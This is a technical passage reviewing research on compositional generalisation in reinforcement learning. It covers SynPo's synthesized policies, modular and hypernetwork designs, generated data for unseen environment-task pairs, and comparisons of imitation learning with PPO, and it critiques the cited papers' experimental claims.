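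In real data, the first few features usually matter a great deal and the rest matter less and less, so there is seldom a fixed number of them. Earlier results for entries missing in a pattern rather than at random required exact low rank or a sharp drop between important and unimportant features. Simchowitz and colleagues allow gradual decay, with the strength of the i-th feature at most C · i^−(1+γ). (This γ is a decay rate, unrelated to the one in the example above.) They analyse two ways of training.

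Single-stage training uses a fixed number of features, r, and fits f and g to the covered blocks by minimising squared error. With unlimited data, the bound on the remaining error scales as r^(6−2γ), so it shrinks as r grows only if γ is above 3. Doubling r cuts the bound by a factor of four when γ is 4, but makes it four times larger when γ is 2, where it gives no useful guarantee. The result also assumes that the learned features are well conditioned, meaning that the weakest is not much weaker than the r-th true feature. Simchowitz and colleagues have no general way to ensure this.

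They give an example of what can go wrong. The correct answer is 1 everywhere, so one feature is enough. A learner with two features can use the second as a marker that is 0 in group 1 and 1 in group 2, for both x and y. The product of the markers is 0 in all the covered blocks, so training error is zero. In the fourth block the product is 1, and the learner predicts 2.

Double-stage training is designed to remove such spare features. The learner first fits a model with more features than it needs, then measures how much each feature varies within the first block and discards those that vary little. The marker is always 0 there, so this step removes it. Finally, the learner fits a smaller model to the labelled data and to the trimmed model's predictions on the first block. With enough data, the error bound scales as r^(−2γ), where r is now the cut-off on the number of features, so the bound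 shrinks as r grows for any positive γ. The procedure also needs unlabelled pairs from the first block, which are easy to get in the kitchen grid because the researcher can list them.

### From numbers to policies

These guarantees concern the average squared error of a predicted number, but an agent acts many times, and each action affects what it faces next. If an agent picks the right action 99% of the time and any mistake is fatal, it completes a 50-step episode only about 61% of the time. A mistake that isn't fatal may still take the agent to a state that no training episode reached, where a bound on average error is little help in predicting its next action.

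Hu and colleagues' policy looks similar to the bilinear predictor, but its bilinearity is in different quantities. Hu and colleagues set the probability of an action as

π(a | s) ∝ exp(ψₛᵀ U(e_ε, e_τ) φₐ + b),

where ψₛ and φₐ are features of the state and the action, and e_ε and e_τ are the embeddings of the environment and the task. For a fixed pair, the score inside the exponential is bilinear in state and action features. The theorem would need it to be bilinear in the environment and the task. The matrix U is a weighted sum of learned basis matrices, and the weights are a nonlinear function of the two embeddings. A flexible enough function could give the right weights on every seen pair and arbitrary weights on the rest, so the guarantee does not cover this policy.

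Making the weights bilinear would bring the scores closer to what the theorem assumes, but the correct scores would also have to be bilinear, and nothing about mazes ensures that. However, each seen pair supplies many states and actions, which is far more information than one number in a table. Counts such as 19 or 36 therefore help identify risky splits but cannot predict how many pairs a policy needs.

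Gaps also occur within a seen pair, because an expert visits only some combinations of state and action. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studies world models, which predict what will happen after a given action. In one training task, Push-T, the agent pushes a block to a target, so the recordings show it moving closer whenever it is far from the block. The test task, Avoid-T, has the same dynamics but requires the agent to keep away from the block. A model trained on Push-T performs poorly on Avoid-T, although each state and each action is familiar on its own. Models given the true positions of objects instead of images also got worse when the goal changed, so Nam and colleagues conclude that poor vision cannot explain the whole failure. A grid that links every kitchen to every chore can therefore still leave the agent without evidence about actions the experts never took.

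### When a learner adds

Data that fit several rules leave the choice to the learner. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, worked out what that choice is for kernel models, which make predictions from the similarity between a new input and the training inputs. Wide neural networks behave approximately like kernel models under some conditions. The theory assumes that similarity depends only on how many parts two inputs share. For a kitchen k and a chore c, the prediction on a seen pair then has the form

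f₁(k) + f₂(c) + f₁₂(k, c).

The last term is specific to the pair and lets the model fit any training data. It drops out on an unseen pair, leaving only the sum f₁(k) + f₂(c).

This is a serious limitation when the right action depends on the combination. Suppose kitchen 2 is a mirror image of kitchen 1. In kitchen 1, the robot turns left for the cup and right for the plate. In kitchen 2, it turns right for the cup, so it should turn left for the plate. If left is +1 and right is −1, multiplying gives (−1)(−1)/1 = +1, which is correct. Adding gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which wrongly turns the robot strongly to the right.

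Kernel models can give wrong answers even when the correct rule is additive. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, the model learns to add two numbers between −4 and 4 after training on every pair that contains a zero. These 17 pairs form a connected L design. But the model stores part of each training answer in the pair-specific term, which is missing at test time. When that term makes up 20% of the representation, every test answer is a third too small, so 4 + 3 gives about 4.7. With three full rows and columns in training, the shortfall is only about 14%. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak, and found the same compression in deep image networks.

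Those networks also behaved roughly additively on unseen combinations, but Lippl and Stachenfeld trained them on tasks that sums of this kind can solve. Deep networks may still learn a multiplicative rule when the data require one. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) derives that reliable recombination requires additive internal representations, and finds that current vision-language models only partly have them. A network with such representations can still give non-additive answers, because later layers can turn an internal sum into a product or a choice.

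### Modules, connectivity and scale

*Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) gives a theory closer to policies. Each task has its own network, whose weights are a weighted sum of a few shared modules, and a learner has to recover the modules from examples. Suppose there are six modules and training combines 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 5 with 6. Training covers every module, but the learner can still fail on the combination of 1 and 6. Reordering a network's hidden units doesn't change the function it computes, so the learner may store modules 1 to 3 with the units in one order and modules 4 to 6 with them in another. Adding modules 1 and 6 then combines the weights of mismatched units. Training on 3 with 4 as well forces all six modules into the same order.

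If kitchens and chores are the modules, this is the same connectivity condition as for the table. Schug and colleagues prove that a learner that fits connected training data perfectly will handle every combination, if it has unlimited data and is the same size as the network that generated the data. One of their experiments uses a small grid world where the agent's preferences have several parts. Splitting the preferences into disconnected clusters raised the error on new combinations, even though the number of training combinations was similar. The learner sees demonstrations of each test task to infer the task's mixing weights, so these tests are not zero-shot.

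*Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) shows that the negative half of the result holds for any learner. If the modules fall into disconnected groups, different sets of modules can produce identical training data, and no method can identify the correct one. But with suitable training combinations, ordinary networks without built-in modules succeeded as the networks and the number of training tasks grew. The number of tasks they needed rose more slowly than the number of possible combinations. Results were noticeably worse when a few modules appeared only rarely, which fits the low scores under CompoSuite's restricted split.

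*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) finds that accuracy falls by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations even with more images of the seen ones, while a greater variety of combinations helps. For someone with a fixed recording budget, this favours recording a new kitchen-chore pair over another hundred demonstrations of an old one.

Redhardt and colleagues also prove that a network can represent the general solution with a number of neurons that grows only linearly with the number of modules. Memorising every combination would take exponentially more capacity, which may be why large networks tend to find the general solution. But there is no proof that gradient descent will find it. Their experiments also use synthetic data whose modules they chose themselves. In a real kitchen the modules are unknown, so nobody can check in advance that the training pairs connect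 them.

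## Building a policy for a pair it was never trained on

An agent that has never washed a plate in kitchen 1 may have trained on other chores there and on washing plates in other kitchens. To use both kinds of experience together, it needs a policy whose parts can be recombined. Designs differ in what they store for each environment and task, and in how they combine the two. Hu and colleagues call their design SynPo, short for "synthesized policies".

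### From two embeddings to an action

In GridWorld, the agent observes the 3 × 3 cells around it and the positions of all the treasures. It can move in four directions or pick up what lies beneath it. SynPo chooses among these five actions in four steps:

1. It looks up an embedding of 128 numbers for the maze, e_ε, and another for the task, e_τ. Training sets these numbers along with the rest of the network, so nobody has to describe the maze or the task.
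2. A small neural network takes both embeddings and outputs 128 coefficients, α₁ to α₁₂₈.
3. The coefficients weight 128 basis matrices Θₖ, which are the same for every pair. The weighted sum is the matrix U(e_ε, e_τ) = Σₖ αₖ(e_ε, e_τ) Θₖ.
4. U gives each action a probability by the formula introduced earlier, π(a | s) ∝ exp(ψₛᵀ U φₐ + b). The state features ψₛ come from an image network that processes the last four observations, φₐ describes the action, and b is the same for every action, so it cancels out.

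Suppose "red, then blue" in maze 7 is an unseen pair. SynPo has an embedding for maze 7 because it trained there on about seven other tasks, and one for "red, then blue" because it trained on that task in about seven other mazes. To keep the arithmetic short, imagine two basis matrices instead of 128, and three actions. Each basis matrix gives each action a partial score, xₖ = ψₛᵀ Θₖ φₐ, and the total is α₁x₁ + α₂x₂. If the coefficient network outputs α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = 1.5 for this pair, an invented example might run as follows:

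| Action | x₁ | x₂ | Total score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move north | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0.84 |
| Move east | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Pick up | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

If the coefficients for the same task in maze 3 are reversed, the agent most likely moves east instead, even though it observes the same thing. A good policy needs this flexibility because the walls that block the way to the red treasure may lie outside the agent's 3 × 3 view.

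When a pair is unseen, only the input to the coefficient network is new. The network has processed both embeddings before, but never together. Every later step uses parts already used in training. If the network outputs poor coefficients for the new combination, the agent will act badly however good the embeddings and basis matrices are.

SynPo also predicts the reward for each action, using the same basis matrices with a second set of coefficients:

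r̃(s, a) = ψₛᵀ (Σₖ βₖ(e_ε, e_τ) Θₖ) φₐ + b_r.

This prediction is meant to give the basis matrices and the embeddings a second training signal, and the agent doesn't need it to act.

### Keeping the embeddings distinct

If the coefficient network memorised an output for each seen pair, the embeddings would carry little information useful for other pairs. To discourage this, Hu and colleagues add two classification losses that train the system to recognise the maze and the task from the agent's behaviour.

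Let xₜ be the list of 128 partial scores for the state and action at step t. Two small networks, g and h, convert this list into vectors that the system compares with the embeddings:

P(ε | xₜ) ∝ exp(g(xₜ)ᵀ e_ε), with loss ℓ_ε = −Σₜ log P(ε | xₜ),

P(τ | xₜ) ∝ exp(h(xₜ)ᵀ e_τ), with loss ℓ_τ = −Σₜ log P(τ | xₜ).

If two mazes had the same embedding, the classifier would always give them equal probability, and its average loss on those mazes could not fall below log 2, about 0.69 per step. Training can only get below that by moving the two embeddings apart. The finished policy doesn't use g or h.

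The total loss is the average over seen pairs of

ℓ_π + λ₁ℓ_r + λ₂ℓ_ε + λ₃ℓ_τ,

where ℓ_π penalises departures from an expert's actions and ℓ_r is the squared error of the predicted reward. Hu and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.01, λ₂ to 0.1 and λ₃ to 0.001.

They call the two classification losses "disentanglement" losses, which overstates what the formulas do. The losses make maze 7 recognisable whatever the task, but they don't require it to alter every task in the same way.

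In an ablation, Hu and colleagues retrained SynPo without one or both of these losses. Removing the maze loss mainly slowed training. Removing the task loss badly hurt success on both seen and unseen pairs, although its weight is a hundred times smaller than the maze loss's. They suggest that the tasks are hard to tell apart. For example, "red, then blue" and "red, then orange" call for the same moves until the agent has picked up the red treasure. Since the task loss matters just as much on seen pairs, it seems to help mainly by getting the agent to learn the tasks at all. The ablation doesn't include a version without reward prediction, so how much that part contributes is unclear.

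### Other ways to join the parts

| Design | What the agent uses on an unseen pair |
|---|---|
| SynPo | Shared basis matrices, weighted according to both embeddings |
| Concatenation | One ordinary network, with both embeddings as extra inputs |
| Modules | The environment's piece of network joined to the task's piece |
| Successor features | Predicted future features, weighted according to the task |
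| Task-only policy | The same policy for the task in every environment |
| Policy conditioned on a description | One network that reads the parts of the task description |
| Hypernetwork | A complete set of policy weights computed from both descriptions |

Concatenation is the simplest option. The network receives the state features and the two embeddings as one long list and must learn how they interact. Hu and colleagues trained this baseline with the same classification losses as SynPo, so any difference in performance between the two comes from how the network combines the embeddings. The baseline did worse without those losses.

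Devin and colleagues introduced the modular design for robots and tasks. Joining two modules that never trained together is risky because the task module has to interpret the output of an unfamiliar maze module. Training on pairs that link many mazes to many tasks encourages the modules to use a shared representation but doesn't guarantee it.

Successor features suit tasks that reward different things in the same world. The agent learns m(s, a), the discounted amount of each feature, such as red treasures collected, that it can expect after taking action a in state s. The action's value is m(s, a)ᵀw_τ, where w_τ lists how much the task rewards each feature, so a new task needs only new weights. But the expected amounts depend on the maze's walls, and the version that Hu and colleagues tested cannot account for the particular maze.

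The task-only policy is SynPo with every maze embedding set to zero. It tests whether the agent needs information about which maze it is in.

### Tasks described by their parts

SynPo gives "red, then blue" a single embedding, with no information that the task shares a colour with "red, then orange". A policy that receives the parts of the task separately can use such overlaps. *Zero-Shot Task Generalization with Multi-Task Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Singh and colleagues, 2017) trained an agent in a three-dimensional world built in Minecraft. Each task combined an action (visit, pick up or transform) with a type of object, such as a pig or a box. The layout changed at random in every episode, so both axes of this grid, action and object type, are parts of the task.

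The agent's network turns the action and the object into an embedding φ(action, object). (This φ is unrelated to the action features in SynPo.) Oh and colleagues added a loss that makes embeddings form analogies, so that visiting a pig relates to visiting a sheep as picking up a pig relates to picking up a sheep:

φ(visit, pig) − φ(visit, sheep) ≈ φ(pick up, pig) − φ(pick up, sheep).

If the first three of these embeddings are (1, 0), (1, 2) and (4, 0), the fourth should be (4, 2). This applies the additive rule for filling in a table to lists of numbers inside the network. Two further terms keep the embeddings of different tasks a minimum distance apart, because otherwise the network could satisfy every analogy by giving all tasks the same embedding.

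The analogy loss raised the agent's success rate on episodes with unseen combinations from 34.8% to 99.5%. Without the loss, the agent succeeded on 99.8% of training episodes. In a harder test, "interact with" meant picking up some kinds of object and transforming others, and the agent had to do this with kinds it had not encountered in training. The loss raised success on this test from 2.2% to 99.7%.

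Part of this success comes from knowledge that the researchers supplied. In the harder test, Oh and colleagues allowed analogies only between objects in the same group, and they acknowledge that the agent could not have succeeded without knowing the groups. An analogy loss is a good choice when the designer knows how the parts relate. SynPo doesn't require this knowledge, which makes it useful for mazes that are hard to describe, but it must learn the relations from the seen pairs.

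At this stage, Oh and colleagues' policy receives coded parameters rather than sentences. A second network, the meta controller, reads a list of simple written instructions and passes the policy one subtask at a time. A planner can also order the subtasks. In *Jointly Learning Predicates and Actions Enables Zero-Shot Skill Composition* (Quartey, Castro and colleagues, 2026), each skill outputs a sequence of actions and predictions of what will become true, such as a barrier being open. A standard planner uses these predictions to arrange skills in orders that the robot never practised. This approach recombines skills over time, so it can complement a policy for unseen pairs but doesn't replace one.

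### Generating the policy's weights

A hypernetwork is a neural network that outputs the weights of another network, called the main network. In the notation of *HypeRL* (2025), these weights are θ = h(z; θ_h), where z describes the situation and θ_h are the hypernetwork's own weights. The main network then maps an input x to f(x; θ). For an unseen pair, z can contain descriptions of the environment and the task.

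SynPo is a restricted version of this idea. In GridWorld, the pair determines 128 × 5 = 640 numbers, one for each combination of state feature and action, and these can only be mixtures of the numbers in the basis matrices. Every pair shares the same image processing.

*DCoPilot* (2026) uses a full hypernetwork to control data centres. The hypernetwork takes parameters of the environment and the reward as input and outputs every weight of the policy. When the operating requirements change, it produces a new policy without interaction or retraining, which helps when control has to adapt within minutes. Because the inputs are numerical parameters rather than entries in a look-up table, it can also accept values it was not trained on, though the resulting policy may not work well for them.

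### GridWorld and THOR results

Hu and colleagues compared five of these designs on the 20 × 20 GridWorld, with 144 seen and 256 unseen pairs. The table shows success rates after imitation learning. Fine-tuning with reinforcement learning then raised these rates further for the three best methods.

| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Seen-unseen gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynPo | 83.3% | 82.1% | 1.2 |
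| Concatenation | 69.0% | 66.1% | 2.9 |
| Task-only policy | 64.1% | 41.5% | 22.6 |
| Modules | 50.9% | 30.4% | 20.5 |
| Successor features | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 |

SynPo leads concatenation by 16 points on unseen pairs and by 14 points on seen ones, so most of its advantage comes from learning the training pairs better. Concatenation also recombines well at this density of seen pairs, scoring only about three points lower on unseen pairs than on seen ones.

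Removing the maze embedding lowers performance by 19 points on seen pairs and 41 on unseen ones. The task-only policy probably learns behavior that suits the seven or so mazes used to train it on each task but works poorly in other mazes.

The modular results varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 34 points on seen pairs. Hu and colleagues suspect that joining modules causes the instability, and note that Devin and colleagues reported a similar problem. Even the best modular runs did only about as well as concatenation. On CompoSuite, however, Hussing and colleagues' modular networks beat ordinary ones, so the GridWorld results don't show that modular networks are worse in general.

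The zero for successor features reflects a failure to learn anything useful. The average reward settled at about −3, which is what an agent earns by moving for the full 300 steps at −0.01 a step without picking anything up. Hu and colleagues conclude that this agent learned only to avoid the penalty for picking up the wrong treasure. Its seen-unseen gap of zero is meaningless because it didn't succeed on seen pairs either.

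In THOR, the agent works from camera images and has to search for objects whose positions it doesn't know. All four methods tested there had lower success on unseen pairs than in GridWorld:

| Method | Seen pairs | Unseen pairs | Seen-unseen gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynPo | 55.6% | 35.4% | 20.2 |
| Task-only policy | 52.2% | 33.3% | 18.9 |
| Concatenation | 47.5% | 25.8% | 21.7 |
| Modules | 51.5% | 14.4% | 37.1 |

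SynPo handles unseen pairs almost perfectly in GridWorld but not in THOR. Its lead over the task-only policy on these pairs shrinks from 41 points in GridWorld to 2 in THOR, and the paper doesn't report the spread across training runs for THOR. On unseen pairs, the task-only policy keeps 63.8% of its success rate on seen pairs and SynPo keeps 63.7%, so the results don't support Hu and colleagues' claim that SynPo holds up best from seen to unseen pairs.

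The lead is probably narrow because THOR's kitchens look different from one another. A camera image may be enough to identify the kitchen, in which case an environment embedding would add little. The GridWorld mazes look alike, so the embedding gives the agent information that it can't get from its view.

The THOR split has 144 seen and 199 unseen pairs, which is 343 of the 399 possible pairs of 19 scenes and 21 tasks. Hu and colleagues don't explain why the other 56 are missing. Perhaps some kitchens lack the equipment for some tasks.

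### New mazes and new tasks

SynPo needs a new embedding for each maze or task absent from training. Hu and colleagues trained SynPo on 100 pairs in their block split. They then randomly initialized embeddings for ten new mazes and ten new tasks and fitted them to demonstrations, keeping the rest of the network frozen.

Hu and colleagues tried two sources of demonstrations. The first has one demonstration of every pair that combines a familiar part with a new one, so each new maze has ten demonstrations, one for each familiar task. The second has one demonstration of every pair in which both parts are new. The table gives success rates, using their column labels.

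| Source of demonstrations | Method | New maze, familiar task | Familiar maze, new task | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with one new part | SynPo | 50.5% | 21.5% | 13.5% |
| Pairs with one new part | Concatenation | 13.8% | 20.7% | 6.3% |
| Pairs with two new parts | SynPo | 42.7% | 19.4% | 12.9% |
| Pairs with two new parts | Concatenation | 14.6% | 18.3% | 7.2% |

By comparison, SynPo succeeded on about 94% of runs on the original 100 pairs.

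The labels for pairs with one new part conflict with the supplement and with a figure caption in the main paper, which both describe new tasks as easier than new mazes. In the success rates that Hu and colleagues publish for individual pairs, the block that averages 50.5% appears to hold familiar mazes with new tasks, which suggests that the two labels are swapped.

That reading is also plausible because a demonstration of a new task shows which two treasures to collect and in what order, while a demonstration in a new maze shows only one route and leaves most of the walls unexplored. But the ranking also depends on the method, since SynPo's higher score and concatenation's lower score are in the same column.

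A demonstration of the exact test pair made surprisingly little difference. With the second source, SynPo had no demonstrations of pairs with one new part, yet its scores on them were only 8 and 2 points lower than with the first source. On pairs with two new parts, it did no better with a demonstration of each pair (12.9%) than without one (13.5%). The weak point is probably the new embeddings, which can only select from behaviours that the frozen network learned on ten mazes and ten tasks. Those behaviours may not include what a new maze requires.

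### Giving actions a common meaning across robots

Joining familiar parts is harder when each part uses its own set of actions. Robot arms usually take commands as joint angles, and the same angles put the gripper in different places on different arms. *Zero-Shot Compositional Generalization for Embodied Manipulation* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for pairs of a robot and a task. The robot counts as part of the environment here, and every robot and every task occurs in training.

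Their method uses the geometry of each arm, which engineers know in advance. A demonstrated set of joint angles determines the position, orientation and opening of the gripper. An encoder turns the joint angles into a code of 32 numbers, and each robot has a decoder that turns the code into joint angles for that robot. Training requires the other robots' decoders to put their grippers in the demonstrated place if a numerical search finds that they can reach it. A policy then learns to output codes from images and instructions, and the robot's decoder converts them into joint angles.

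Without this cross-robot training, each decoder can reproduce its own robot's demonstrations perfectly and still decode another robot's codes incorrectly. Li and colleagues show that reordering the entries of a robot's code and reversing the sign of some of them doesn't affect how well the robot reproduces its own actions. Schug and colleagues' modules with mismatched hidden units have the same weakness. When a decoder received another robot's code, the average gripper error was 302 mm without cross-robot training and 4 mm with it.

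Li and colleagues tested the method with existing robot policies in RoboTwin, a simulator of two-armed robots. The table gives success rates for two of the policies.

| Training | OpenWAM, seen | OpenWAM, unseen | FastWAM, seen | FastWAM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each robot's own joint angles | 75.3% | 34.8% | 82.9% | 9.7% |
| Gripper positions, converted to joint angles by a solver | 75.8% | 41.5% | 83.1% | 25.2% |
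| Codes without cross-robot training | 76.3% | 33.4% | 83.9% | 17.7% |
| Codes with cross-robot training | 80.1% | 42.9% | 84.4% | 26.3% |
| The same, plus a geometric loss on the policy | 78.7% | 46.5% | 84.0% | 29.8% |

The full method raised the success rate of a third policy, π0.5, from 17.0% to 33.6% on unseen pairs, while its success rate on seen pairs stayed at about 97%. In a second simulator, the three policies' success rates on unseen pairs rose from 3–12% to 29–44%.

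A simpler change, predicting gripper positions and using a solver to find the joint angles, achieves most of the improvement. It accounts for about 15 of the 20 points FastWAM gains on unseen pairs, and about 7 of the 12 OpenWAM gains. The learned decoders add a few more points and issue commands faster.

Policies still do much worse on unseen pairs than on seen ones, even though the gripper error has fallen to a few millimetres. The remaining failures probably have more to do with how the policy interprets its camera images, for example when deciding to close the gripper. An average may also hide large differences between pairs, as *Same Scene, Different Task* (2026) found for robot policies on combinations without demonstrations.

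This training includes some information about the held-out pairs, because a robot's decoder learns to reach gripper positions taken from another robot's demonstrations of the held-out task. The decoder receives no images or joint movements of its own robot doing that task, so the policy still has to recombine what it learned from other pairs.

### Generating data for the missing pairs

Researchers can also fill the gaps in the training data without changing the policy's design. Gur, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Environment Generation for Zero-Shot Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator to build practice environments, such as web pages made of forms and menus, at a difficulty matched to the agent's level. This method requires a simulator for the agent to practise in. *Iterative Compositional Data Generation for Robot Control* instead generates the experience directly,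 for combinations that have no recordings.

The combinations come from CompoSuite, restricted to one robot arm (the IIWA), which leaves 64 combinations of object, obstacle and objective. The system has expert data for 14 of them, and the test covers 32 of the other 50.

The generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise step by step. It generates one step of experience at a time, consisting of the state, action, reward, next state and whether the episode ended. Each robot, object, obstacle and objective has its own encoder and decoder, and a transformer learns how these parts affect one another. To generate data for a plate behind a wall, for example, the model uses the plate and wall encoders, even if no recording contains both.

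The procedure then runs in rounds:

1. Train the generator on all the data collected so far.
2. Generate about a million steps of experience for each combination that lacks good data.
3. Train a separate policy on each of these synthetic datasets by offline reinforcement learning.
4. Run each policy in the simulator, and add its dataset to the training data if the success rate exceeds a threshold, initially 80%.

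The threshold falls when several rounds produce no new datasets. A successful dataset for one combination also improves the generator's model of each part of that combination, which can help with other combinations that share a part.

After four rounds, the policies succeeded in 55% of runs on the test combinations, up from about 33% after the generator's first training. Nearly every test combination had at least one success. Generators without separate encoders for each part also improved from round to round, by 15 to 17 points, but started lower.

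The paper also trained policies directly on the 14 combinations, without synthetic data, and tested them on the unseen ones. A policy with the new architecture succeeded about twice as often as one with hand-designed modules, and about as often as the policies from the first round of synthetic data. The advantage of data generation therefore came from the later rounds. A reinforcement learning agent given the same expert data and 100,000 steps of practice on each test combination hardly ever succeeded.

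The procedure also runs policies on the test combinations, which is another reason not to compare the 55% directly with the zero-shot scores of Hu and colleagues or Li and colleagues. The paper reports about 20,000 simulator steps per combination over four rounds, none of which update a policy or the generator. These steps do determine which datasets enter the next round and which policies to keep. The paper also describes ten test runs after every 5,000 training updates, up to 50,000 updates, which would take ten times as many steps.

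Keeping the best of many short tests also inflates the score. If a policy's true success rate stayed at 50%, the best of ten tests with ten runs each would average about 74%. All the generators benefit from the same selection, so their ranking is more reliable than the 55% figure. Testing each selected policy on a fresh set of runs would remove the inflation.

Separate encoders kept a smaller advantage in a larger experiment that trained on 56 of the 256 combinations. A generator needs less built-in structure when it trains on many combinations. A generator with no such structure came within 15% of the return from real data when it trained on 182 or more combinations, but fell far behind with 56. All of these experiments use exact positions and velocities from a simulator. Generating equally useful camera images for an unseen pair would be considerably harder.

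## Training by imitation or by reinforcement learning

The GridWorld and THOR success rates in the tables above come from agents trained by imitation learning. Researchers disagree about whether training on the seen pairs by reinforcement learning makes an agent better at unseen ones, partly because reinforcement learning usually also involves more data, a wider range of situations and more computing time.

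### Practising the seen pairs

Hu and colleagues trained their agents by behaviour cloning. The loss in state s is −log π(a* | s), where a* is the expert's action. Suppose two routes around a wall are equally short and the expert went left. A policy that gives each route a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69, and training pushes it towards going left, although going right would earn the same reward.

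Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, doesn't need an expert. The agent runs its current policy, while a second network, the critic, estimates how much reward to expect from each state. An action that led to more reward than expected has a positive advantage A, and one that led to less has a negative advantage. PPO then maximises the average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A),

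where ρ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and "clip" keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, an action that had a probability of 0.5 and turned out well earns no extra credit for rising above 0.6 in one update. This limits how far a few lucky episodes can move the policy. The agent then collects new episodes and repeats the process.

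Hu and colleagues used PPO to fine-tune their three best GridWorld methods for 20 million steps, an average of at least 460 episodes for each of the 144 seen pairs. Over three training seeds, SynPo's mean success on unseen pairs rose from 82.1% to 96.16%. The task-only policy improved moderately but remained far behind. The paper reports that the concatenation network overfitted, but also that PPO improved transfer for all three methods. Both can be true if the network's success on unseen pairs rose at first and then fell.

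SynPo's large gain from reinforcement learning probably reflects better play in GridWorld on any pair, rather than better recombination. After imitation, SynPo failed on 16.7% of runs on seen pairs and 17.9% on unseen ones, so closing the gap between them could have added little. The experiment also can't separate the effect of reward from the effect of more training, because no version of SynPo received a matching amount of extra expert data. The concatenation network overfitted with the same algorithm, so learning from reward evidently doesn't prevent overfitting by itself.

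### What a fair comparison holds equal

Imitation and reinforcement learning should start from the same model and train on the same environment-task pairs. Matching the amount of data is harder, because a researcher can count demonstrations, successful episodes or all episodes.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared the two methods in language models. They trained models on mathematics and tested them on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on the other tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised fine-tuning, which is imitation applied to a pretrained model, did worse on the same questions, but it had received only one answer to each question, while reinforcement learning had generated eight. Fine-tuning came close to reinforcement learning when it received as many correct answers as reinforcement learning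 had found, about 39,000. The two were roughly equal when the researchers also added about 98,000 incorrect answers to match the total number of answers.

Training by imitation on the best mixture of answers even beat reinforcement learning. However, 90% of that mixture came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning is unnecessary.

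State coverage, the range of situations included in training, is the hardest thing to equalise, because a reinforcement learning agent visits new states as it learns. One could let an agent act on its own and have an expert label the right action in each state it reaches. The agent would then train with the imitation loss on states it had reached itself, which would show whether coverage or the loss makes the difference.

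The two methods rarely use equal compute either. *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as helping robot models generalise better but requiring much more compute for training. Someone with the same resources might instead record demonstrations of more environment-task pairs, so a comparison that fixes the number of pairs can favour reinforcement learning.

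### New routes in known buildings

*Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (Song, 2025) compared PPO with behaviour cloning in Habitat, a simulator of building interiors. Both agents learned from scratch and used the same recurrent network, except that PPO also had a critic. Each agent received camera images and the goal's position relative to its own. Training used four buildings, with 2,000 pairs of start and goal positions in each. The PPO agent practised travelling from start to goal, while the behaviour cloning agent learned to copy the shortest path for each pair.

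Some tests used new start-goal combinations in the same buildings, which resemble unseen pairs in the grid. Others used routes in 14 new buildings. Song reports the success rate and success weighted by path length (SPL), which gives less credit to successful runs that take detours.

On the training routes, behaviour cloning scored about 96% on both success rate and SPL, and PPO's SPL was 13 points lower. But PPO scored higher on both measures in the new buildings and on new routes in the known buildings, where its success rate was 96.75%. Its lead was larger in success rate than in SPL.

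Song then doubled the number of expert paths. Behaviour cloning nearly caught up in SPL but stayed well behind in success rate. Its two scores were equal, so it either took the shortest path or failed, probably because perfect demonstrations never show how to recover from a wrong turn. Wrong turns were more likely in the test because the agents sampled their actions from the policy's probabilities instead of always taking the most probable one.

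Training on four buildings instead of one improved both methods' performance in new buildings but reduced it on new routes in known buildings, especially for behaviour cloning. Adding training environments can therefore improve one kind of generalisation while worsening another, at least when the network stays the same size.

Song attributes PPO's lead to "stitching". An agent that sets out for the kitchen and ends up in the hall has still learned part of a route, which it can later join to part of another. Song proposes that this happens through temporal-difference learning, where the estimated value of a state carries information from one episode to another. But the PPO objective in the paper uses the total reward from each episode, which doesn't pass values between episodes. No experiment removed the failed episodes to see whether generalisation suffered. Wider state coverage could produce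 the same scores without stitching.

PPO also received a reward for every step that shortened the walking distance to the goal, and it failed completely without that reward. Calculating the reward requires a map during training, which a robot in an unmapped house would lack. Song predicts that PPO would keep its lead in success rate even against unlimited shortest-path demonstrations, but doubling the number of demonstrations once is weak evidence for that.

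### Robots that read images and instructions

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models, which take a camera image and a written instruction and output movements. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one such model, OpenVLA, to put objects into containers in a simulator. They used up to 64,000 demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning, but the model's success rate stopped improving at about 16,000, both in training conditions and on unseen objects and tables, so a shortage of demonstrations can't explain its remaining failures.

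The PPO version started from 140 demonstrations and then practised. It overtook the best fine-tuned model on unseen objects and tables after about 400,000 steps. By the end of training it was 42.6% better there, and about equal in the training conditions. The advantage depended on what changed:

| What changed in the test | Examples | PPO compared with supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Vision | New tables, textures and image noise | About equal |
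| Semantics | New objects, containers and wordings | Better |
| Execution | New starting positions, an object that moves during the episode | Much better |

In one case the fine-tuned robot kept trying to grasp an object it was already holding. The robot trained with PPO had learned to recover from failed grasps and from objects that moved. Its training episodes covered more of the workspace and more gripper angles than the demonstrations, which all came from the same motion-planning software. Differences in state coverage would explain this pattern well, since reinforcement learning helped most where a robot has to correct itself and least with unfamiliar images. Human demonstrators fumble and correct themselves, so their recordings might narrow the gap. Most of these tests involve new objects or positions rather than new combinations of familiar parts.

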